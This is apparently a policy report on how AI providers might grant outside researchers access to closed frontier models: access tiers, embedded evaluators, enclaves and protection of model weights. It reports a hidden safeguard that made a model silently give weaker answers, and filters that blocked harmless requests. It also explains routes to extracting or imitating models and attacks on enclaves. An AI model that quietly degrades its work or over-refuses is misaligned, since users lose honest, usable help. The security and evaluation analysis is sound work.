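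Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, so $1,000 buys at most 20 million. Split evenly among forty researchers, that is half a million each, enough for a small study but not for a year's work.

Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't answer unsuccessful ones or give reasons for rejection. It reserves non-public models for very few partners, who test them before release. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can get an exemption from the usage policy if the employee requests it and the company approves. Knowing someone at the company can therefore matter more for an outsider than a good application. Academic collaborations often start through personal contacts, but such contacts are a poor basis for choosing among governments, and they favour laboratories whose staff trained or worked in the same few places as the provider's.

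### The ban on building competing models

A laboratory that passed every check so far would still be bound by the provider's terms of service. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using its services to develop competing products, expressly including developing or training any AI or machine learning model. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) calls the clause absurdly broad because, read literally, it could restrict almost any AI research. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

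Providers plainly don't enforce their non-compete clauses against everyone who trains a model, since many AI researchers write their training code with Claude. But a public institution can't base a national programme on the hope that a company will overlook a breach of contract, and its lawyers would probably object. It is also unclear what counts as competing. A model that a laboratory trained for its own country's civil service and never sold might still count if it led the government to cancel a contract with the provider.

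The two sides could agree on a written exception that replaces the general ban with narrower limits. It might allow the researchers to:

- ask the model for help with training code and failing runs;
- adapt open-weight models for the laboratory's own science;
- train new models up to an agreed amount of computing.

The researchers would need permission to exceed the limit on computing, and could not train a model on answers from the provider's system or sell a general-purpose model while the agreement lasted. The computing limit is the easiest of these restrictions to check, since a large run is hard to hide. The provider would find it harder to tell whether the researchers had used what they learned, and shouldn't forbid them to use it, since learning is the purpose of the arrangement.

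### The limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic built the restriction into a model instead of relying only on its terms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The launch post described filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter detected a forbidden request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would receive a notice.

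Anthropic left another safeguard out of the launch post and disclosed it only in the 319-page system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. The safeguard limited Fable's usefulness for developing frontier language models, such as building systems that prepare and run pre-training, building infrastructure to train across many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable would appear to help as usual but give weaker answers, and users would not be told or switched to another model.

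Anthropic listed three possible methods. It could alter the user's request before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal signals to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could fine-tune a small set of weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

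Anthropic gave its reasons in the same passage, and most of them remain in the revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. It feared speeding up other developers whose systems would be as risky as its own but might have weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms already banned such use, and that enforcing the ban through technical measures would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

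This explains the limits better than the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* offers a plausible reason for hiding them. People who attack a model's safeguards often use software that tries thousands of requests and learns from each refusal. A visible notice reveals that an attempt failed, while a slightly worse answer reveals very little. But as the post also points out, it isn't clear why Anthropic then used visible limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more urgent.

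Researchers objected within hours, some of them to the limit itself. The post argues that frontier development has no clear border with other AI research, including safety work that involves training models, and that Anthropic's filters have often blocked harmless requests. The people its author talked to about the limit couldn't tell whether their own projects would trigger it, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports a worry that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly.

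The secrecy drew the stronger criticism. If users can't see that a filter has misfired, they can't report the mistake, and the company can't use their complaints to improve the filter. Outsiders also can't notice if the limit grows to cover more subjects. A researcher whose experiment fails has to wonder whether the model caused the failure. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his own work. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible filter, as it had for other subjects, and thought the hidden one looked more like a way to protect the company's market position than a safety measure.

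Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse rule. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he suggested that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier AI development, while everyone else could. He reasoned that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition. But the company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. His rule might still narrow the gap between companies, which was his other complaint.

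On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filter. It published a revised system card on 11 June.

The limit on frontier development remained. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user receives a notice. Through the API, the system blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can have it sent to another model automatically. One reader of the LessWrong post soon triggered the new filter by asking Fable to check and repair the mathematics in a published machine learning paper, although this was not frontier development. The reader thought the weaker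 model's work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

That experience suggests the visible limit does fairly little harm to beginners. A team learning to manage its first training run will mostly ask about problems that a slightly older model can solve. A company close to the frontier loses more, because it needs help with problems nobody has solved. The hidden version would have been much worse for beginners, who are the least able to recognise a deliberately weak answer.

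Critics disagreed about whether the change was enough. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, asked for a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards after checking who they were.

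No provider appears to have opened such a programme by October 2026. The September launch post for Fable 5.1 names two routes to a less restricted model, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. It describes changes to the cyber, biology and distillation safeguards but doesn't mention the limit on AI development, so it leaves unclear whether that limit still applies. Joining the cyber programme wouldn't help, because it relaxes only the cyber safeguards. The laboratory's director would have to negotiate an individual exception, and should ask for written confirmation of which filters apply to the laboratory's account.

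### When rivals admit each other

Competing developers can still give each other access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2025 for safety testing. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* summarises the exchange. Each company received API access to the other's models with some safeguards relaxed, looked for faults that the developer's own tests might have missed, and published its findings that August. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry needed to work out a standard for safety and collaboration despite the competition for talent, users and products.

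That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using the coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. It said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

The exchange worked partly because each side had something the other wanted. It was also short and limited to testing, and neither company needed to learn how to build a model. The laboratory has no frontier model to offer, but it might offer tests in a language that the provider's staff don't speak, or specialists who can judge the model's answers in their own field. This would give the provider a reason to continue the arrangement, although the laboratory would still depend on the provider much more than the provider depended on it.

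### Tying access to capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes access rules that would apply across providers and divide AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 systems are for learning and have deliberately limited abilities, so anyone may download them. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, with identity checks and usage recording that become stricter as the system becomes more capable. Tier 3 covers frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with full logging and no public download.

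Each system receives a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose a coding agent scores 2 for capability, 1 for its field and 2 for use and safety, but 3 for autonomy because it works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. It goes in Tier 3, and a developer can't move it to a lower tier by describing it as a teaching aid.

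Toh and Jain also set a ceiling on the breadth of access, *X*, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously):

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The ceiling *B* never rises as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. This rule sets the direction of change but no numbers, so two regulators could both follow it and still disagree about whether to admit fifty organisations or five thousand. The proposal also classifies systems in much more detail than applicants, so a provider would still need its own checks to decide which organisations to admit to Tier 3.

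The tiers suit a developer who is behind. Toh and Jain argue that learning how AI works doesn't require the most capable model. But working with a weak model may not teach researchers to manage a powerful one, since the two may fail in different ways. The laboratory could therefore give all forty researchers Tier 1 systems to take apart and retrain, and seek supervised Tier 3 access for the few who will be responsible for testing and operating a stronger system.

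### Who should choose

In every programme so far, the provider makes the final choice. It has little to gain from refusing a hospital, but a developer may become a competitor, and the provider can turn down a safe applicant for commercial reasons while citing safety. The Fable case made outsiders more suspicious. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly.

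Providers can reasonably reply that they built the model, understand its risks better than outsiders do, and will take much of the blame if a recipient misuses it. They can also say that a company has no general duty to train its competitors. Anthropic argues that a developer without adequate safeguards could create the same dangers Anthropic is trying to control, and that terms of service won't stop a developer who intends to ignore them.

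If inadequate safeguards are the real concern, though, a developer that can demonstrate good ones should have some way to qualify for access. A provider that refuses all developers, whatever their safeguards, is probably protecting its business, at least partly. The argument also fits the forty researchers poorly, because they are asking to learn the safe handling that the provider says other developers may lack.

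Toh and Jain discuss three options for who assigns the tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is quick, but nobody independent checks the result. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which carry authority but are slow to set and crude. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, that apply common published criteria. An institute in the provider's country might not seem neutral to a foreign laboratory, so a panel with members from several countries would be easier to accept.

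An outside body could check an applicant laboratory's identity, security and safeguards well enough, but it would be less able to judge which training methods the provider can reveal without harming its business, or whether the provider has engineers and computing capacity to spare. The provider could reasonably keep those decisions, while the outside body decides whether an applicant is safe to admit. A provider that refused an approved applicant would then have to give a commercial reason openly.

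Without a law, none of this requires a provider to grant access, and a company that sees the laboratory as a threat will find a reason to refuse. A provider can still make its process fairer by publishing its criteria, keeping sales staff out of the review, and giving refused applicants a written reason and an appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. The director should ask about these measures before sending the laboratory's research plans to a company that may later compete with it.

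## Choosing how deep access goes and where the model runs

Once a provider has admitted the forty researchers, the two sides have to agree on how much of the model the researchers may see and change, and on whose machines it will run. These choices are partly independent. A provider can let outsiders study a model's internal signals while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can put a copy in the laboratory's building that returns only answers.

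### From answers to full inspection

Each level of access opens up one more part of the process by which a language model produces text. The software splits the input into tokens and turns them into lists of numbers. The numbers pass through dozens of layers, and each layer uses its weights to calculate new ones, called activations. At the end, every token in the model's vocabulary gets a score, or logit. A formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

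p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

With access to answers alone, the researchers see only the tokens the software picked. That is enough to learn to write good instructions, design workflows and test how the model behaves. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that testers can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs this way, so their results depend on how skilfully they draw out the model's abilities. The provider exposes little beyond the answers, though a recipient could train an imitation model on them.

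Without giving deeper access, a provider can also offer a different version of the model, such as an early checkpoint, a version never trained to refuse requests, or the ordinary model with its filters off. Giving a malicious user a powerful model without refusals is probably more dangerous than giving them the token probabilities of a well-protected one, so depth of access alone is a poor measure of danger.

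Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers who can read it in full can often tell whether the model lacked an ability or its training made it refuse. They can also see where a plan went wrong. The same text would help someone trying to imitate the model, because it gives them worked solutions instead of bare answers. A provider can show only a summary, but the summary may leave out the step the researchers needed.

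Probabilities save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in a thousand tries. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, a tester who sees only answers needs roughly 100,000 of them. An interface that returns probabilities can supply the figure in one request, because the tester can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. (This works only for one exact wording, and the same harmful content can take many forms.)

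The scores can also reveal how wide the model's layers are. The model's last step multiplies a list of, say, 10,000 numbers by a fixed table to produce scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out that number, which is the width of the layers. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens reveals less.

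Activations can reveal information in a model that doesn't appear in its answer. Researchers commonly look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something in the activations, such as whether a statement is false. The volume of data makes it hard to send activations to the researcher. A model with 100 layers that each pass on 10,000 numbers produces a million numbers per token, or two megabytes at two bytes each, so a document of 1,000 tokens yields two gigabytes. It is easier to run the researcher's code next to the model and send back only the result. This also protects the provider, because, as Bucknall and Trager point out, a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the exact activations.

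When the researchers fine-tune through an interface, they upload examples, the provider's software trains the model, and the adapted model stays on the provider's servers. They learn to prepare data, measure what the model gained and notice what it lost. They learn much less about running the training, because the provider has already made most of the technical decisions. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so the provider has to check the uploaded data or test the adapted model.

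Full inspection lets the researchers read and change anything inside the model, and train it with their own loss function, the formula that measures its errors. They can switch off part of a layer to see what it contributed, or copy activations from one input into the processing of another. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to allow the most accurate tests and carry the greatest risk that someone reconstructs the model. The provider doesn't have to hand over the weights, since the researchers can work through an interface or at the provider's offices. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying full inspection on a closed model.

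### Access levels for evaluators

Deep access is of little use to someone who knows nothing about the model or has only a few days. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine depth, information and time into access levels. The table lists the main items. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: answers, reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusals, filters on or off | Grey-box: unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, the filters' responses | White-box: full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function |
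| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | Settings and tool connections, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data and how the company selected it, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

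The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They think frontier companies could offer AL2 now. Companies often haven't even given outside evaluators enough time. Those evaluating Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got about a week.

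These levels suit developers less well, because developers mainly want to know how a model was made. An account of how the company filtered its data, produced synthetic data and chose the data mix would help them train their own model, whereas the gradients of a finished model would not help them much. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about disclosing information could offer deeper model access instead. That is a fair exchange for an evaluator, but it would deny developers most of the information they want.

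Twenty business days is also too short for a developer, since it leaves time for perhaps one small fine-tuning project. The same version of the model has to stay available for about a year so that staff can compare their spring and autumn results.

Charnock and colleagues also list the risk that evaluators who work for several companies will carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Under supervised access, a developer takes part in order to gain tacit knowledge, so the provider can't treat every such transfer as a leak and has to decide in advance what it is willing to teach.

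### What researchers asked for in 2023

Researchers complained about the limits of ordinary interfaces well before anyone proposed these levels. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and analysed 66 safety papers. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied models that the researchers could access internally. Of the 18 academic papers, only one studied such a model, 10 used open models and 5 used an API. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) relied on an API alone. The sample probably overstates the firms' share of safety research, because the search began with papers published by five AI organisations.

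Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided whether they pursued a project. Eight complained that providers disclosed too little about their models. One published analysis explained a model's behaviour by assuming it was trained on human feedback, but its author later learned from credible sources that the model wasn't. Seven interviewees mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models. One of them doubted the value of studying how an open model kept track of variables when it could barely do so. A model's ordinary answers were often enough for testing behaviour, though a statistically sound experiment could be expensive for an academic group.

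Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers create a "research API" with five additions: better information about each model, logits and a choice of sampling methods, continued access to old versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Model families would be especially useful to the forty researchers, who could compare models of several sizes with the same training to practise predicting the results of large training runs from small, cheap ones.

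Some of these complaints are weaker now. The best open models trail closed ones by months, so a researcher who wants to examine the internals of a capable model has choices that barely existed in 2023. The complaint about missing information still holds. In June 2026, hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 left users similarly unsure of what they were studying.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

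*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what a careless or hostile recipient could do with each kind of access. The researchers wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including people from frontier companies. Google supported the project.

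In the matrix, a high rating means the access is a primary route to the harm, a medium rating means it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low rating means it contributes little. These are the ratings that matter most for a developer's request, with a dash where the matrix gives none.

| Access | Stealing the model | Learning enough to build a similar one | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Keeping access after permission ends |
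|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, reasoning and logits | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | – |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | High |
| Training data and methods | – | High | Medium | Low | – |
| The machines that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk. They call the risk ratings indicative, and a provider should treat them as expert opinion, not as measured frequencies. The categories are also broad. "Reading internals" covers both seeing activations for a few inputs and reading all the weights, though only the second gives someone a copy of the model.

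The column on building a similar model lists knowledge of training methods, data and alignment techniques as a threat. Builders seek access partly to gain this knowledge, so a provider can reduce the risk only by teaching them less.

Hurel and colleagues also use the labels AL1 to AL3, but they put the model's raw reasoning and its system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A director who asked a provider for "AL1 access" might get less than expected, so it is safer to list the functions needed.

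### The provider's cloud

In most supervised access, the model runs on the provider's servers or those of a cloud company the provider trusts, which gives the provider the most control. The provider could offer any of the depths of access described above, but each function takes engineering work, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the time or experience to set up the safeguards.

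The laboratory has its own reasons to hesitate about using a hosted model. Its unpublished research passes through a foreign company's machines, a dispute or a broken connection stops its work, and its engineers get no practice in keeping a large model running. These drawbacks seem tolerable for a first year. The researchers would probably learn more from fine-tuning a hosted model and reading its probabilities than from a local copy that gave them only answers.

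### A desk in the provider's offices

Outsiders can also work inside the provider. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the first partner. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic explained that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. It admitted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

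On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. The embedded team works separately from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

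Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other partners get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access. A provider could treat a developer the same way, starting with one small project and extending access if it goes well.

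OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
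- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that, depending on the task, assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Goodfire's work appears to give outsiders the kind of look inside a closed frontier model that Charnock and colleagues had not found in January.

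Critics said this fell well short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but objected that the projects are short, that OpenAI limits whom the assessors may talk to, and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

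A developer would probably learn more from having staff work at the provider's offices than from any interface, because they could watch experienced people make decisions. Such a placement would be hard to get, though. If Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR, which doesn't sell competing models, a developer should expect to see less than METR does. Some restrictions that weaken an evaluation would do less harm to training, because a trainee can learn a lot from a few approved engineers who explain things well, while an evaluator has to be free to look where the company would rather it didn't.

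### A shared research facility

Researchers can do some of the work of studying a model's internals without a provider. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University leads with funding from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open-weight models for people who lack the chips to run them. It has hosted the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Storing those weights at two bytes each would take at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips.

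An NDIF user writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change. Their software sends it to the facility, which runs it inside the model and returns the results. One running copy of the model can serve many people's experiments, which keeps the cost down.

If the facility admitted them, the forty researchers could learn to inspect a large model there before they signed an agreement with a frontier company. But NDIF works with models that are already public, so it doesn't have to keep their weights secret. A closed provider would have to trust the facility's staff and security before it installed a model there. It could instead copy NDIF's design on its own servers and let approved researchers send their programs to the model.

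### A secure enclave

With a secure enclave, the laboratory could host a model whose weights its own administrators can't read. The provider delivers the weights encrypted. The chip produces a signed statement of which software it is running, a step called attestation, and the provider's server checks the statement. If the software is the approved version, the server releases a key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The provider can later end access remotely by refusing to renew the key. The enclave can also hide the laboratory's questions from the provider.

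This protection depends on the chip and the approved software, and an ordinary bug in either could expose the weights. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring how long operations take or by tapping the wires between processor and memory. Physical attacks are a greater concern here than in a commercial cloud, because the recipient controls the building and has months to try. The model's answers still leave the enclave, so the enclave doesn't prevent anyone from using them to imitate the model. Charnock and colleagues add that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

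Like a sealed centrifuge, an enclave also hides the parts that a learner would most like to study. The approved software could release selected measurements, such as activations for the laboratory's own inputs, but the two sides would have to agree on them beforehand. An enclave is a poor substitute for trust in the site, and is most useful as extra protection where the provider already has that trust.

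### The recipient's own data centre

In 2025, Los Alamos was running OpenAI's o3 on its own supercomputer, the best-known case of a closed frontier model at a recipient's site. OpenAI announced the agreement that January and said researchers at the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. It promised a careful review of uses in nuclear security, and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

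The laboratory runs the model on a classified network, so OpenAI presumably can't monitor its use or switch it off as it could with an API. OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory's guards, its vetting of staff and the laws against leaks. The public announcements don't specify who has legal custody of the weights, whether OpenAI may inspect the copy or what happens to it when the agreement ends. The forty researchers could make little use of this precedent, because few laboratories can offer an American company the security of a nuclear weapons site under American law.

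Microsoft was more cautious with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies signed a binding agreement on security after consulting the American and Emirati governments. In May Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that a later phase could bring advanced chips and model weights to the Emirates. He said Microsoft couldn't yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and had considered a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted entry. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

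In December 2024 the American government reportedly approved the export of advanced chips to a site in the Emirates that Microsoft operates. Microsoft had to bar certain people from the site, including employees of organisations headquartered in China. The machines would be in the recipient's country, but the provider would run them and could keep custody of any model weights on them.

A laboratory that mainly wants to keep its data in-house could accept a similar arrangement. It needs its own copy of the model only if it must be able to continue when the provider can't or won't serve it. In that case, the agreement should specify who holds the keys, who may enter the room where the model runs and how updates are delivered. A laboratory that wants to learn to run a large model on its own machines can practise on an open-weight one, which avoids disputes over custody.

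### The least access for each kind of expertise

Deeper access takes more of the provider's engineering time and adds risk, so the provider is more likely to agree if the laboratory asks only for what its purpose requires. The matches below are judgements, because most of the evidence comes from evaluators and nobody has compared these arrangements among developers who are learning.

| Expertise | Least access to the model | Information and time | Place |
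|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Answers | Ordinary documentation, for as long as the work lasts | Provider's cloud |
| Testing | Answers, full reasoning and token probabilities, with relaxed safeguards for a few staff | The provider's test methods and results, and at least 20 business days per model | Provider's cloud, with an open-weight model at a shared facility for studying internals |
| Adapting | Fine-tuning through an interface, on a version that stays available | The settings and method of the fine-tuning, for about a year | Provider's cloud, or an open-weight model on the laboratory's machines |
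| Building | Checkpoints and a family of smaller models, with no need for the weights of the strongest one | Methods of selecting data, training logs and regular contact with engineers, for a year or more | The laboratory's machines for its own training runs, with periods in the provider's offices |

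## Guarding against theft, imitation and leaks

Once the provider and the laboratory have agreed on what the researchers may see and where the model will run, the provider has to make sure it doesn't give away more than it intended. It could lose four things, and a safeguard against one loss may do nothing to prevent the others.

Someone could steal the model's weights, or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation. A visitor could learn one of the provider's secret methods, such as how it chooses its training data. An outsider could also use the model through a recipient's account, perhaps without the recipient's knowledge.

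| Loss | Main safeguards | Cost to an honest recipient | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Let very few people and programs read them, and cap outgoing data | No copy to take apart, and a tight limit on bulky results | A large transfer nobody can explain, or a copy on the internet |
| Imitation | Identity checks, quotas, monitoring, and summaries in place of full reasoning | Less privacy, and occasional blocks on legitimate experiments | Thousands of similar requests from linked accounts |
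| Secrets of method | Divide knowledge among teams and agree on what to teach | Some questions go unanswered | A rival uses an unpublished method, though it may have found it alone |
| Outsiders on an account | Named users, approved devices and short-lived keys | More logins, and no lending of accounts | Use at odd hours, from new places or on unapproved subjects |

All four have happened to AI companies. In the cases below, outsiders obtained weights only from Meta and Mistral. In the distillation campaigns and the Mythos case, they used models that stayed on servers they didn't control.

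### Two leaks by people with permission

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave copies to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. The largest version took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. Meta had screened the applicants, but it had no technical means of stopping one from passing on the weights.

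In January 2024 a strong model of unknown origin appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise its model. A watermark can help trace a leak and may deter one, but it can't stop people from sharing the file once it is out.

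In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites press reports of both incidents and counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Two cases can't establish how often gated downloads leak, because nobody reports the downloads that stay private, but they show that a model can leak without a break-in. If the forty researchers and their system administrators could all read a model file, the provider would be relying on the judgement of every one of them.

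The damage to Meta and Mistral was small. Both published other models openly, and Meta released LLaMA's successor for commercial use that July. A company that earns its income by selling access to a closed model would lose far more, so it has good reason to refuse to provide any copy that the recipient's staff can read.

### Capping outgoing data

A provider that keeps the model on its own server sends users only answers, which are much smaller than the weights. RAND observes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Most uses don't require anyone to read the full weights, so a provider can put them behind an interface that resists copying.

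A token of English text takes up about four bytes. A user who receives a million tokens a day, far more than anyone could read with care, therefore gets about 4 megabytes. At that rate, a file of 1.05 terabytes, the size used as an example earlier, would take one user about 700 years to receive:

1,050,000 megabytes ÷ 4 megabytes per day = 262,500 days

Ten thousand such users would together receive the same amount of data in about 26 days. The forty researchers would need 18 years.

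The provider could cap the laboratory's server connection at one gigabyte a day, six times what forty heavy users need for text. A thief using the whole connection would then take almost three years to copy the model file, and the model would be old by the time the copy finished. On an ordinary fast line, the same transfer would take a little over two hours.

Capping outbound data works better for supervised access than for a big public service. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes of text, so a copy of the weights wouldn't stand out in the total, and the owner would have to cap each server separately. A server for forty people sends little legitimate traffic, so a stolen copy would be harder to hide.

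The provider also has to limit every other route, including backups, maintenance connections and staff who can remove a disk. It should assume that a thief would accept a compressed copy, like the one that leaked from Mistral. Compressing the weights to half their size would halve the time needed to transfer them out.

The cap would most restrict researchers who study the model's internals. At two megabytes of activations per token, as in the earlier example, a gigabyte a day covers only 500 tokens, or about a page of text. This is another reason to run their analysis where the model runs.

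### RAND's security levels

A cap on outgoing data is one of many measures. For its study of model weight security, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier companies. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

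| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand an attack by about ten professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and SL5 an attack by about a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion.

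Outsiders can only estimate providers' security levels because, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, companies don't state them publicly. An older forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most companies at SL2 or SL3 and suggested that SL5 might take five years of research and development. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can stop most criminals but probably not a determined state.

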